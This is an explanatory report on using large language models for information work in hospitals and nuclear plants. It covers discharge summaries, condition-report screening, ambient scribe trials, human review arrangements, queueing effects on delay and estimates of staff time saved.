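# Human review of large language models that take over information work in hospitals and nuclear facilities

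## The work that is handed over and what human review means

Hospitals and nuclear power plants depend on people who read, sort, summarise and pass on records. Doctors treat patients and technicians repair equipment based on what those people write. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to write responses to questions, speech transcripts or documents, can now do part of this work. Organisations that use LLMs for this work usually have a person check the output before anyone acts on it. This is called human-in-the-loop review.

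The models take over information roles, meaning jobs or parts of jobs that consist of reading, sorting, summarising, coding or passing on information for others to act on. This work is very different from having a machine run a reactor or diagnose a patient, but a mistake in a summary can still hurt someone, often several steps later and in another building.

### From the ward to the family doctor

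Suppose a 74-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat comes into hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer. The ward doctors stop the blood thinner, treat the ulcer and decide that she should restart the drug after two weeks if a blood test is satisfactory. That decision is recorded in one note from the third day of her stay, among dozens of other notes, test results and drug charts.

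Nurses are the first to summarise this record. At each change of shift, the outgoing nurse goes through the day's entries and tells the incoming nurse, who relies on that account for the rest of the shift, what matters. If the outgoing nurse doesn't mention that the patient's blood pressure has been slowly falling, the incoming nurse may recognise a second bleed too late.

When a patient is ready to go home, a ward doctor, often a junior one, reads through the record and writes the discharge summary. It gives the diagnosis, the treatment, the drugs that the ward started and stopped, the results still outstanding and the tasks for the family doctor. In many hospitals a pharmacist checks the summary's drug list against the ward's chart. The hospital then sends the summary to the family doctor, who never saw the patient on the ward and usually has little other information about the stay. Someone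 at the practice files it, enters codes for the diagnoses, updates the list of repeat prescriptions and books any blood tests needed. The patient, her pharmacy and the next hospital that admits her all rely on that updated record.

A mistake about the blood thinner can cause opposite kinds of harm, even in a summary that reads perfectly well. If the summary omits that the ward stopped the drug, the practice renews the prescription and the ulcer may bleed again. If it records the stop but omits the plan to restart, she goes without protection against a stroke, perhaps for months, because nothing in her record prompts anyone to ask.

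### From a condition report to a repair

The nuclear counterpart of the patient record is the condition report. Any worker who notices a problem writes one, and problems range from a crack in a pavement to an unsafe operating condition, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, a page from NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association. Each plant produces hundreds of these reports a week, and dozens of people review them, according to R&D World's *Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries (MIRACLE)*. The reports feed the plant's corrective action programme. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Corrective Action Program* defines this as the system by which a utility finds and fixes problems, which includes evaluating their safety significance, setting priorities and tracking them until they are corrected.

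Suppose a worker finds oil leaking from an auxiliary feedwater pump, a standby pump that supplies cooling water when the normal supply fails. An NRC document outlines one plant's procedure, which requires that the shift manager be told immediately of any concern about equipment or safety. The shift manager relies on the worker's description to judge whether the pump could still do its job. If the manager wrongly decides that it could, operators will be relying on a standby pump that may not run.

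Several people then review the written report. *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), which the vendor Nuclearn prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), describes the usual order. The worker's own manager checks the report for quality, accuracy and severity. A screening committee, or at some plants a set of coordinators in different departments, decides whether the problem is a "condition adverse to quality", roughly a deficiency that could affect safety or the plant's quality assurance. The committee also ranks the problem's severity, names the group responsible for it and issues the first actions. Other reviewers check whether the plant must report the event to the regulator. A group of mid-level and senior managers may then review the rankings again.

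At screening, the committee often assigns a report to the wrong owner, but EPRI notes that departments are used to passing such reports along. A wrong severity ranking is much more serious. Ranking the oil leak too high takes engineers away from other problems, while ranking it too low leads to a shallow investigation, and the plant then risks a repeat of the event or an equipment failure.

After screening, the leak becomes a maintenance job. *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues, 2024) sets out the remaining phases for American plants: staff define the scope of the work, plan it and assemble a work package, schedule it, carry it out and document what they found. The technician at the pump relies on the package and may get hurt if the planner left out a valve that has to be shut first. Engineers who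 search old reports for patterns rely on the closing entry and the codes someone attached to it.

More people read a condition report than a discharge summary, but the extra readers are a stronger defence against errors only if they take the task seriously. After an incident, NCNR (2023), a research reactor centre in the United States, described its own corrective action programme as ineffective and poorly implemented, and said that staff had learned to see it as a paperwork exercise at best.

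### Work that appears on no list

Staff in both flows do things that no procedure mentions. The junior doctor notices that the drug chart still lists the blood thinner two days after it was stopped in the notes, and phones the pharmacist. A member of the screening committee remembers a similar leak last spring and calls the worker to ask how fast the oil is dripping.

Evidence of this work appears in attempts to automate the rest. EPRI rates the level of effort an investigation deserves as medium to hard to predict, partly because managers sometimes raise it for their own reasons, such as wanting to stop a recurring problem. In *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models (LLMs)*, de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2024) found that some reports at the Canadian nuclear operator Ontario Power Generation were too vague to label well. They proposed a chatbot that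 would ask employees for more detail as they file a report, much as a screener does by telephone.

Redesigning a job can easily eliminate such work. Al Rashdan and colleagues broke plant maintenance work into defined decisions and actions, estimated the staff time for each and identified 131 steps for AI to automate. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but a list of steps will tend to miss a call that a planner makes because something looked odd, since that call has no fixed place in the sequence. If a model then takes over the listed step, the call may stop without anyone having decided that it should.

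### How a model writes a summary or picks a label

EPRI explains how a model learns with a sentence much like the worker's report, in which the auxiliary feedwater *blank* had an oil leak on a certain date. Someone who knows nuclear plants would guess "pump", "seal" or "bearing", but never "dog". Training puts a model through millions of such exercises and adjusts its internal numbers each time, until words that appear in similar contexts have similar values. The LLMs behind today's writing tools mostly learn to predict the next fragment of text, and further training then makes them more likely to follow instructions.

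The software gives the model the patient's record and an instruction to write a discharge summary. The model calculates which fragments of text are likely to come next, adds one of them, and repeats this until the summary is complete. No step in this process checks the summary against the patient's actual condition. Similarly, "pump", "seal" and "bearing" may all fit in a sentence about a leak at a nuclear plant, so the model can write a plausible sentence that names the wrong part.

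When the record states a fact plainly, the model will usually reproduce it, because the record makes the right word likely. Errors are more likely when the record is incomplete, very long or contradictory. The model can then write something plausible that the source does not support, which is called a fabrication or, more commonly, a hallucination. It can also leave out something important, such as the plan to restart the blood thinner, which is called an omission. Fluent prose is not evidence that the text is free of these errors, because training rewards likely wording whether or not the content is true.

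Classification works the same way, but with a very short output. De Costa and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, the text of each condition record and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the record described a safety event. People had already labelled the records, about one in ten of them as safety-related. With the first wording of the instruction, the model agreed with the human labels on only 29.3% of 100,000 records. Staff at the company tend to mention safety in almost every report because that gets work prioritized, and the model labelled a great many routine problems as safety events.

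The researchers then rewrote the instruction. They listed the factors that managers use, and added that a corrective action does not by itself make an event safety-related and that a very small likelihood of harm may not count. Agreement rose to 78.9% with the same model. But the share of genuine safety records that the model labelled correctly fell from 99.2% to 89.3%, which means it missed about one in ten, up from fewer than one in a hundred.

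GPT-4 is several generations old and its scores are out of date, but the trade-off remains with newer models. A committee used to judge reports one at a time. Now whoever writes the instruction, or sets the score above which a report counts as serious, decides in advance how the model will treat thousands of them.

### Retrieval, and what a citation is worth

A model on its own has only its training and the text the user supplies. Retrieval adds a search of stored documents. The software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. De Costa and colleagues used 1,536 numbers per record and found that most safety-related records clustered together. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages closest to it and gives them to the model, which writes an answer from them, often with references.

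This gives the model a text to copy from and lets the reader check the answer against it. How much a reference proves depends first on how it was added. If the software attaches a link to a passage it retrieved, the document at least exists, but if the model writes the reference as ordinary text, the document may not exist, as a lawyer discovered after citing a nonexistent court case in an argument.

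An answer can cite a real source and still be wrong. A summary might say "restart blood thinner after two weeks" and cite the note from day three, which made the restart conditional on a blood test. The note might also be out of date because a consultant changed the plan on day five. If the search missed the day-five note, nothing in the summary will show that it is missing. Nuclear plants have the same problem with superseded versions of a procedure. A citation shortens the check, but someone still has to read the source and occasionally look for a document that the answer does not cite.

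The state of the underlying records also matters. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a study of AI at work, found no evidence of success among organisations that had tried to use AI to extract information from messy internal data. Without well-ordered data to search by conventional means, those organisations had no clear reference point for checking the AI's answers.

### From doing the task to supervising it

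Armstrong and Shah wrote for a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) working group on generative AI and the future of work. Between 2023 and 2025, the group interviewed AI leaders at more than 20 companies, including hospital systems. One common use it identified was to address what it calls the bottleneck problem, in which a growing volume of near-routine tasks that take skill keeps experts from more complex and interesting work.

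The clearest cases of information work being handed over to language models are in healthcare. During the COVID-19 pandemic, patients got used to sending their doctors questions online, and doctors and nurses had to answer these on top of their appointments and notes, often in the evening. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital network, tried one tool that drafts replies to patients and another that turns the recording of a visit into a clinical note. A second hospital system built a tool to summarise patient notes for nurses' handovers, because the handovers had been running so long that nurses often got home late.

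In the study of work processes, "bottleneck" has the narrower meaning of a step whose limited capacity makes everything behind it wait. The two senses can refer to different steps. A tool may save a doctor an hour of typing without sending any patient home sooner if the patients are waiting for the pharmacy, so time savings need to be measured both in the doctor's work and in the patients' wait.

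The working group's main finding about jobs is that workers move from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Armstrong and Shah compare this change to the arrival of autopilots in the 1950s and to machinists who went from guiding a mill by hand to watching it run a program. They also observe that supervisory jobs vary widely. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace have interesting, well-paid and intense work, while people who mind automated machines in factories are often paid less and are harder to recruit. Reviewing LLM output could resemble either kind of job.

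These findings come largely from interviews with managers at big, established firms, and Google's Digital Future Initiative helped fund the work. They are good evidence of what organisations intend the reviewer to do, but much weaker evidence of what a tired doctor does with the fortieth draft of the day.

Armstrong and Shah assume in their study that experienced doctors will review notes quickly because they know what a proper note should look like. This assumption is especially doubtful because a wrong note from an LLM also looks like a proper note. To catch the error, the reviewer needs to know what happened, and some reviewers know much more than others. A doctor who checks the note of a visit was in the room an hour earlier. The ward doctor who signs the discharge summary may have been off duty on day three and would have to go back to the record. The family doctor cannot check the summary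 against the ward record without access to it. People also tend to accept a machine's output and search less for evidence against it, which is known as automation bias, so a reviewer's signature can provide very little assurance that a document is correct.

### Approval, monitoring and audit

The phrase "human in the loop" does not specify when the person acts. According to Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), it was still undecided who these humans are, what the loop is and where they fit in it. For safety, the useful distinction is whether the person can stop a mistake before it takes effect.

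Under approval before release, an output takes effect only after a person has accepted or corrected it. For example, a summary goes to the practice only after the doctor signs it. This is human-in-the-loop review in the strict sense. It offers the best chance of stopping an error, but a queue remains because every output waits for the reviewer.

Monitoring with power to intervene means the output takes effect unless someone steps in. For example, software might assign each condition report to a department while a coordinator watches the list and reassigns any that look misrouted. This works if the coordinator sees the mistake in time and has the authority and the means to reverse it. The coordinator may have days to redirect a report about an office chair, but very little time to redirect one about the feedwater pump.

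An audit examines a selection of finished work. The NRC already audits plants' corrective action programmes this way, whether people or software screen the reports. Its current inspection procedure, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), in force since 1 September, requires at least seven in-depth follow-ups of selected issues a year, half-yearly reviews of trends and a team inspection every three years, in addition to the checks inspectors make during other work. This is a small selection compared with hundreds of reports a week, and inspectors take risk into account when choosing it. An audit can expose a weak programme, but it cannot show what share of all reports the screeners got wrong, and it comes too late for any report the plant has already acted on.

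A single system can combine these arrangements. EPRI recommends that screening software process the reports on which it has high confidence and leave the rest to people. The reports left to people get human approval, while those the software processes get monitoring, an occasional audit, or no review. A manager could truthfully say the system has a human in the loop, even though no person had read most of the reports before the plant acted on them.

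## Measure the delay and the time saved in hospitals

Hospitals are turning to language models largely because records take up so much of a doctor's day. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) cites a large American study from 2016 in which doctors spent about 49% of their working time on electronic records and other desk work. In a survey of nearly 1,400 emergency physicians cited in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, 31% reported more than six hours a week of after-hours charting. The hope is that doctors will type less and pay more attention to the patient, which *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) calls "keyboard liberation", a phrase taken from the cardiologist Eric Topol.

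To test this, a hospital needs to measure both working time (the minutes someone spends on a document) and delay (the time from when someone needs the document until they can act on it). Researchers have mostly measured working time and burnout. The closest they usually come to measuring delay is counting how many notes doctors finish the same day.

### Ambient scribes

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. Researchers have tested scribes more thoroughly than most other hospital writing tools, and the journal *NEJM AI* published two randomised trials of them in 2025.

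In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, Nabla users cut their time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 17.2%. DAX users cut theirs by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

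UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* gives the same result in seconds. Nabla users averaged 4 minutes 30 seconds per note before the trial and 3 minutes 49 seconds during it, a drop of 41 seconds. But doctors in the control group, who had no scribe, also got 18 seconds faster. The difference is 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes over 20 notes. Comparing only the Nabla users' times before and during the trial would make the saving look nearly twice as large.

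These averages include visits without a scribe. Doctors used Nabla in 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%, so the saving in a visit with a scribe was probably larger. Using a scribe in every visit might not triple the benefit, because doctors may have skipped the visits where they expected it to help least.

Doctors in both scribe groups reported less strain than the control group. On a task-load scale of 0 to 400, DAX users' scores fell about 40 points more than the control group's. Nabla users' scores fell about 32 points more, a difference just short of statistical significance. Burnout scores improved by roughly 7% with either product. DAX saved almost no time, but its users' strain scores improved about as much as Nabla users' did. One possible reason is that the doctors knew who had been given a scribe, and people who expect a tool to help may rate their work as easier. Scribes may also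 make the work less tiring without making it much shorter. Doctors reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, so they still need to read them carefully.

The second trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, randomly assigned 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to receive a scribe made by Abridge in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week period (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). Those still waiting served as the comparison group. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), burnout fell by 20%, time in notes by 21 minutes and work outside working hours by 30 minutes, with the time measures scaled to an eight-hour day.

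The time saved outside working hours is doubtful. Scaling the log data to an eight-hour day produced some extreme values, and when the researchers removed the highest 3% of observations, the saving shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The time saved on notes held up in a similar check, at about 20 minutes. Practitioners in Wisconsin used the scribe for a median of 71% of their notes, which may partly explain why their results differed from UCLA's.

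The Wisconsin team also assessed note quality in two ways. Professional coders rated how well the diagnoses in 6,110 notes matched the final billing codes. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 out of 10, against 5.94 for notes that people wrote alone. These ratings are useful to a billing department, but a note can support the right billing code and still give the wrong dose. A separate assessment of 7,966 notes covered accuracy, omissions, usefulness and style. Scores were highest for comprehensibility and lowest for how well the notes drew information together, but Afshar and Baumann do not compare notes written with and without the scribe on these measures.

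Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, had 160 clinicians at an academic medical centre try two ambient scribes in random order. Burnout fell with both products, and clinicians spent about three minutes a day less on notes with the better one. The time they spent on records outside scheduled hours hardly changed. All the participants were volunteers and no control group worked without a scribe, so the trial is better evidence for which product a hospital should choose than for whether it should buy either.

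The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), covers 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 1,809 of whom had access to a scribe. It was not randomised, and at four of the five centres clinicians chose whether to have a scribe. The researchers compared how time use changed for clinicians with and without scribes. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation, a fall of about 10%. Their total time in the record fell by only 13 minutes, or 3%, and their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on other work in the record, such as checking notes for accuracy or answering patients' messages.

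Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation, but only 32% of those with access used it that much.

In the same study, little of the time saved went to extra appointments. Clinicians with a scribe delivered about 0.5 more visits a week than expected from the comparison group's trend. This difference was mostly a smaller decline, since unadjusted average visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8 a week among clinicians with a scribe and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the rest. None of the five centres required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe, and a few minutes saved between visits can't shorten a waiting list by much unless the appointment schedule changes.

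The effect of AI on documentation time is still uncertain. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, gives a pooled reduction of 0.24 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61. Doctors' experiences also vary. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, one doctor reported saving 15 minutes a day, while another called the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

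The evidence on burnout is more consistent, though the most striking figures come from the weakest study designs. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but the study had no control group. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-centre study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the modest time savings are unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout. Clinicians told the Wisconsin team that they gave patients more attention and that their work took less mental effort. If those are the main benefits, they are a good reason to buy a scribe, but a hospital shouldn't count them as hours saved in its budget.

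### Draft replies to patients' messages

Some hospitals try to reduce the work of answering online messages by using software that drafts a reply before the doctor opens the message. The doctor can edit the draft or write a new reply.

Two studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because their models were much weaker than today's. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues followed 162 clinicians at Stanford before and during a pilot of AI-drafted replies. The clinicians used about 20% of the drafts on average and spent as long on their messages as before, but they reported a lower task load and less work exhaustion. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues found that doctors with access to drafts spent about 22% more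 time reading and wrote replies about 18% longer, but took the same time to reply.

Newer models will probably produce more usable drafts, but doctors still have to read each draft as well as the patient's message, and reading a draft they then discard wastes time. A hospital testing such a tool should therefore record the share of drafts that doctors use, how long doctors spend reading, and how long patients wait for an answer. It should also have someone rate the replies that doctors send, since a longer reply isn't necessarily better.

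### Discharge summaries

A draft discharge summary could save the ward doctor searching as well as typing, but most researchers have not tested this. Takayama and colleagues list 16 earlier studies of LLMs that write discharge summaries and other clinical documents, and 14 of them assessed only the model's unedited text. In the other two, clinicians finished sooner when they started from a draft, but nobody rated the quality of the edited documents. One of these two was a small simulation, which *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* lists as having 10 paediatric emergency physicians and 40 notes.

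Takayama and colleagues measured time and quality in a pilot randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025. Of the 21 doctors they randomised in the eye department, 17 took part. Each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated patients. Eight doctors edited drafts that an LLM had produced by extracting facts from the record and inserting them into a template. The other nine filled in the same template themselves. The researchers also kept the unedited drafts for comparison.

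Writing a summary from scratch took about seven and a half minutes. Doctors who started from a draft were on average 59 seconds faster (confidence interval from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost). For referrals, they were 53 seconds slower (from 7 seconds saved to 113 seconds lost). Neither difference was statistically significant in the primary analysis. Both were significant in a secondary analysis that treated each doctor's six documents as independent observations. The primary analysis deserves more weight because it allows for the fact that a slow writer tends to be slow on all six.

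The researchers point out that referrals vary more in style, so doctors may have lost time reworking drafts that followed a rigid template. The order of the tasks may also have slowed them down. Every doctor wrote the summary first, and those who wrote it from scratch already knew the case well when they reached the referral. Those who had edited a draft may have needed to go back to the record.

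The results for quality were better. Specialists who did not know how each document was produced gave edited drafts higher average scores in nearly all of six areas, including accuracy, conciseness and possible harm. On an overall scale of 0 to 10, edited summaries averaged 7.8, summaries written from scratch 6.9 and unedited drafts 6.0. For referrals, the averages were 8.0, 6.8 and 5.3. In the primary analysis, the improvement over doctors working alone was significant only for referrals, which were also the documents that took longer.

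The doctors' edits clearly improved the drafts, which is encouraging for human review. But the trial was small and used tidy, simulated records. A stay that involves several departments and a change of plan on day five would be a much harder test. A single specialist rated each case, and the specialists correctly guessed the origin of 76% of the summaries written from scratch, so their ratings may not have been fully blind. The eye department had also developed the software with a company. The trial did not measure burnout.

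### Nurses' handover summaries

A handover takes up two nurses at once, and the outgoing nurse can't leave until it is finished. The long handovers that Armstrong and Shah describe are a good reason to try a summary tool, but they don't show how much time it saves. There is far less evidence on the time saved by handover summaries than by scribes.

A useful trial would randomly assign wards or shifts to use the tool, then record when the outgoing nurse leaves, how long the two nurses talk and how long the incoming nurse spends checking the summary afterwards. Suppose the tool replaces ten minutes of conversation with five minutes of conversation and five minutes of checking. The outgoing nurse goes home earlier, but the incoming nurse starts work no sooner. The researchers would also need to compare the summaries with the records and ask both nurses about strain. A spoken handover lets the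 incoming nurse ask questions, and shortening the conversation may remove some of those questions along with the repetition.

### From minutes saved to time spent waiting

Saving a minute on each document can shorten the wait by much more than a minute, or by hardly anything, depending on how busy the queue is. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for one person who deals with documents one at a time:

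average time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

Time in the system is the time from a document's arrival until the person finishes with it. The arrival rate is the number of documents that arrive per hour, and the service rate is the number the person can finish in an hour of steady work.

Suppose 10 discharge summaries an hour fall due and the doctor responsible can write 12 an hour. The average time from when a summary falls due until it is ready is 1/(12 − 10) of an hour, or 30 minutes. The doctor spends five of those minutes writing the summary, and it waits for the other 25. If an LLM drafts the summaries and the doctor can review 20 an hour, the average falls to 1/(20 − 10) of an hour, or six minutes. The doctor saves two minutes of work per summary, and each summary is ready 24 minutes sooner on average.

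The same tool has much less effect in a quiet queue. With only two summaries an hour, the average falls from six minutes to just over three.

Once drafts are easy to produce, people tend to ask for more of them. The hospital might add a plain-language version for the patient, a separate letter for each specialist and a summary for every transfer between wards. If arrivals rise to 18 an hour, the average time is 1/(20 − 18), or half an hour, the same as before the hospital bought the software. The hospital now produces 18 documents an hour instead of 10, and the extra documents may well be worth having, but on average nine are in the system at once, up from five. A faster model would not help, because review is now the bottleneck and drafts are already waiting for the doctor.

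| Situation | Arrivals per hour | Capacity per hour | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor writes each document | 10 | 12 | 30 minutes | 5 |
| Doctor reviews drafts | 10 | 20 | 6 minutes | 1 |
| Cheap drafts bring more documents | 18 | 20 | 30 minutes | 9 |

The average time is also sensitive to small increases in workload. One more document an hour doubles it to 60 minutes. At 20 an hour, the formula no longer applies and the backlog keeps growing.

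The formula depends on assumptions that a ward only partly meets. It assumes that documents arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate below the reviewer's capacity. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. A single reviewer takes documents in order of arrival and never stops while any are waiting. No document leaves the queue unreviewed, and the system has run long enough to reach a steady state.

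Discharges bunch around the ward round, and doctors stop reviewing whenever a patient needs them. Both make the wait longer than the formula predicts. Reviews that vary less in length make it shorter. If every review in the last example took exactly three minutes, the average would be about 16 minutes rather than 30. A hospital can therefore use the formula to see where a delay comes from, but it should take its actual waiting times from its own records.

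It also shows how little can be learned from the Kyoto trial about delay on a busy ward. Suppose seven summaries an hour fall due and one doctor writes them at the speed of the trial's control group. The average time from a summary falling due to its completion is about 56 minutes. With the trial's average saving of 59 seconds per summary, it falls to 26 minutes. At the two ends of the confidence interval for that saving, it would be 12 minutes or 113. A difference of a minute or two per document, too small for a pilot trial to measure reliably, could determine whether the tool shortens the queue or lengthens it.

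To find the bottleneck, a hospital can record when someone requests each document, when the draft is ready, and when the reviewer opens and signs it. If most of the delay falls between the draft being ready and the reviewer opening it, the hospital needs more review capacity or fewer documents. A second reviewer who shares the queue and works at the same speed would cut the 30 minutes in the last example to just under four, under otherwise similar assumptions. The hospital could also stop producing documents that nobody reads.

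The easiest way to raise capacity is for the doctor to read each draft faster. This will happen without anyone deciding on it, because a doctor with nine drafts waiting feels pressure to skim. It would look like an improvement on the hospital's dashboard, since the service rate goes up and the queue gets shorter. To detect the change, someone would have to check how long each draft stayed open as well as when it was signed, and even then they would not know how many errors the doctor had missed.

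## Measure the delay and the time saved in nuclear facilities

The nuclear industry doesn't seem to have published anything like the randomised trials of ambient scribes. Plants have bought tools that search documents, sort condition reports and draft text, but most figures for time saved are estimates, usually from people who develop or sell the tools.

According to *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, nearly all of the 94 operating reactors in the United States could use AI in their work in 2026, and most had started to. But a plant can use a tool every day without knowing whether it saves time.

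### What the paperwork costs

In Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear*, Brad Fox, who runs Nuclearn, says that early designers expected 300 or 400 people to run a plant. Many sites now employ 700 to 800 or more per reactor, and Fox blames documentation, compliance and procedure writing. Nuclearn sells software that does this work, so he has a reason to describe it as bloat.

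Al Rashdan and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory that specialises in nuclear energy, also think the cost is high. They cite one utility's finding that a simple maintenance job can cost tens of thousands of dollars because so many people handle it before and after the repair. A plant does thousands of maintenance jobs a year.

A typical plant with two reactors also produces as many as 15,000 condition reports a year, according to Hodges, Hess and Burr (2021) in *Use of Data Analytics to Obtain Cost Reductions and Performance Improvements*. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* puts the cost of reviewing them at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, apparently for the whole industry.

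Plants may also struggle to replace the people who do this work. Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development* cites a 2022 estimate that around a quarter of nuclear workers were over 55. If a plant can't hire another experienced engineer, an hour of an existing engineer's time is worth more than the hourly wage.

### How MIRACLE sorts a condition report

INL's tool for condition reports is MIRACLE (Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries). Before INL developed it, plants had tried general-purpose text analysis, found that it worked poorly and often dropped it after a pilot. INL obtained records from the corrective action programmes of 39 American reactors and built methods specifically for those records.

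When the report about oil leaking from the auxiliary feedwater pump arrives, the software first cleans up the text with fixed rules and splits it into words or parts of words. It then turns these into numbers. One old method counts each word. A better one gives more weight to words that are frequent in this report but rare in others, so "feedwater" counts for much more than "the". A third method, embedding, is the one retrieval software uses to compare texts by meaning.

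A statistical model then compares these numbers with patterns it learned from past reports that people had classified. Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues describe the result in *MIRACLE* as a confidence score for whether the report describes a condition adverse to quality. The leaking pump might get 0.97 and a crack in the car park 0.04. The plant has to decide what to do with reports that score in between, such as one that gets 0.6.

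In its guidance, EPRI tells plants that train such a model to identify the data that people had at the time of each decision. Old records also contain information added later, such as the findings of the investigation. A model that learned from those additions would do very well in tests on old records and much worse on a new report.

MIRACLE can also work without past classifications. Topic modelling finds words that tend to occur together, such as words about smoke and burning, and uses them to group reports. Similarity analysis compares a new report's numbers with those of earlier reports, so it could find the report of last spring's oil leak even if the worker who wrote it used different words.

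Most of these methods are older than LLMs. Word counts, topic models and classifiers trained on labelled records don't generate text, so they can give the pump the wrong score but can't invent details about it. Ahmad Al Rashdan told Reuters Events that MIRACLE combines "ChatGPT-type language processors" with several custom-built neural networks. The 2024 study by his team added generative models to the older methods and compared an LLM with a topic model on whether a text was about fire. An LLM is easier to adapt because a plant can describe a new category in a written instruction, as de Costa and colleagues did, instead of collecting labelled examples.

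There is little evidence of how much time MIRACLE saves. Krome and colleagues expect savings equivalent to several full-time staff per plant and state that the software performs 5% better than other products, but they name neither the products nor the measure. Al Rashdan told Reuters Events that the machine beat humans in every test. Interpreting this claim requires knowing who decided the right answers. If the right answers were the screening committee's own past decisions, the committee would be right by definition and no machine could beat it. At least one utility had MIRACLE in its screening software by 2024, and its staff hours before and after would be much better evidence.

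### The estimate for work packages

The 2024 study went beyond condition reports to cover the whole process of preparing and carrying out maintenance. Al Rashdan and colleagues estimated the share of staff time that AI could save at each step, then scaled this up to a year's work at one reactor. The consultancy ScottMadden helped them validate the time estimates.

| Phase | Current cost per reactor per year | Estimated saving | Share saved |
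|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | $1.53 million | $0.88 million | 57.6% |
| Scoping | $2.50 million | $2.13 million | 85.2% |
| Planning | $7.79 million | $7.72 million | 99.1% |
| Scheduling | $1.96 million | $1.32 million | 67.2% |
| Carrying out the work | $4.45 million | $1.78 million | 40.1% |
| Documentation afterwards | $0.16 million | $0.14 million | 84.4% |

The study's headline saving is $14.5 million per reactor per year, although the savings from the individual phases add up to about $14.0 million. Both figures are projections that assume AI would do the listed steps well.

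More than half of the saving comes from planning, where the estimate leaves only about $70,000 a year for human work. If the plant prepares 2,000 work packages a year, that is $35 per package, or about 20 minutes of a planner's time at $100 an hour. A planner probably can't check in 20 minutes that a package includes every valve the technician has to shut. But even if a planner spent five hours on each package, the work would cost about $1 million a year, and most of the estimated $7.7 million saving would remain.

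The bigger doubt is whether the AI can do the work. Al Rashdan and colleagues also broke down the estimated savings by the type of task the software would do. Reviewing documents, writing new text and structuring scattered information offered the largest savings, but in 2024 the researchers considered none of these ready for use in plants. Sorting and comparing text were closer to ready but would save somewhat less. Models have improved a lot since then, so that judgement may be out of date. The savings estimate would still need to be tested at a plant.

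The largest item, at around $4.0 million a year, was having software review documents. Plants that want people to review the AI's output can't count all of that as a saving, because some of the human review the software would eliminate is the safeguard they rely on.

All of these figures are labour costs, so they don't show how much sooner the plant would fix the pump. A planner might finish the package two days earlier, only for the job to wait three weeks for a new seal. To measure the delay, a plant would have to record when each job enters and leaves each phase and what it waits for in between.

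### Searching two billion pages at Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear plant, has about 2 billion pages of documents. Maureen Zawalick, a vice president at the plant, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that staff probably spend around 15,000 hours a year searching them. That equals about seven and a half full-time jobs, and even a perfect search tool could save no more than that on searching alone. An engineer looking for one valve's history may spend much of the day reading documents that turn out to be irrelevant, and it's unclear how much of that time Zawalick's estimate includes.

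In November 2024, the start-up Atomic Canyon announced that it was installing its search software, Neutron Enterprise, at the plant. The team had first tried commercial AI models, which struggled with nuclear jargon. So Atomic Canyon trained its own models, called FERMI, on about 53 million pages of public NRC documents, using Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer.

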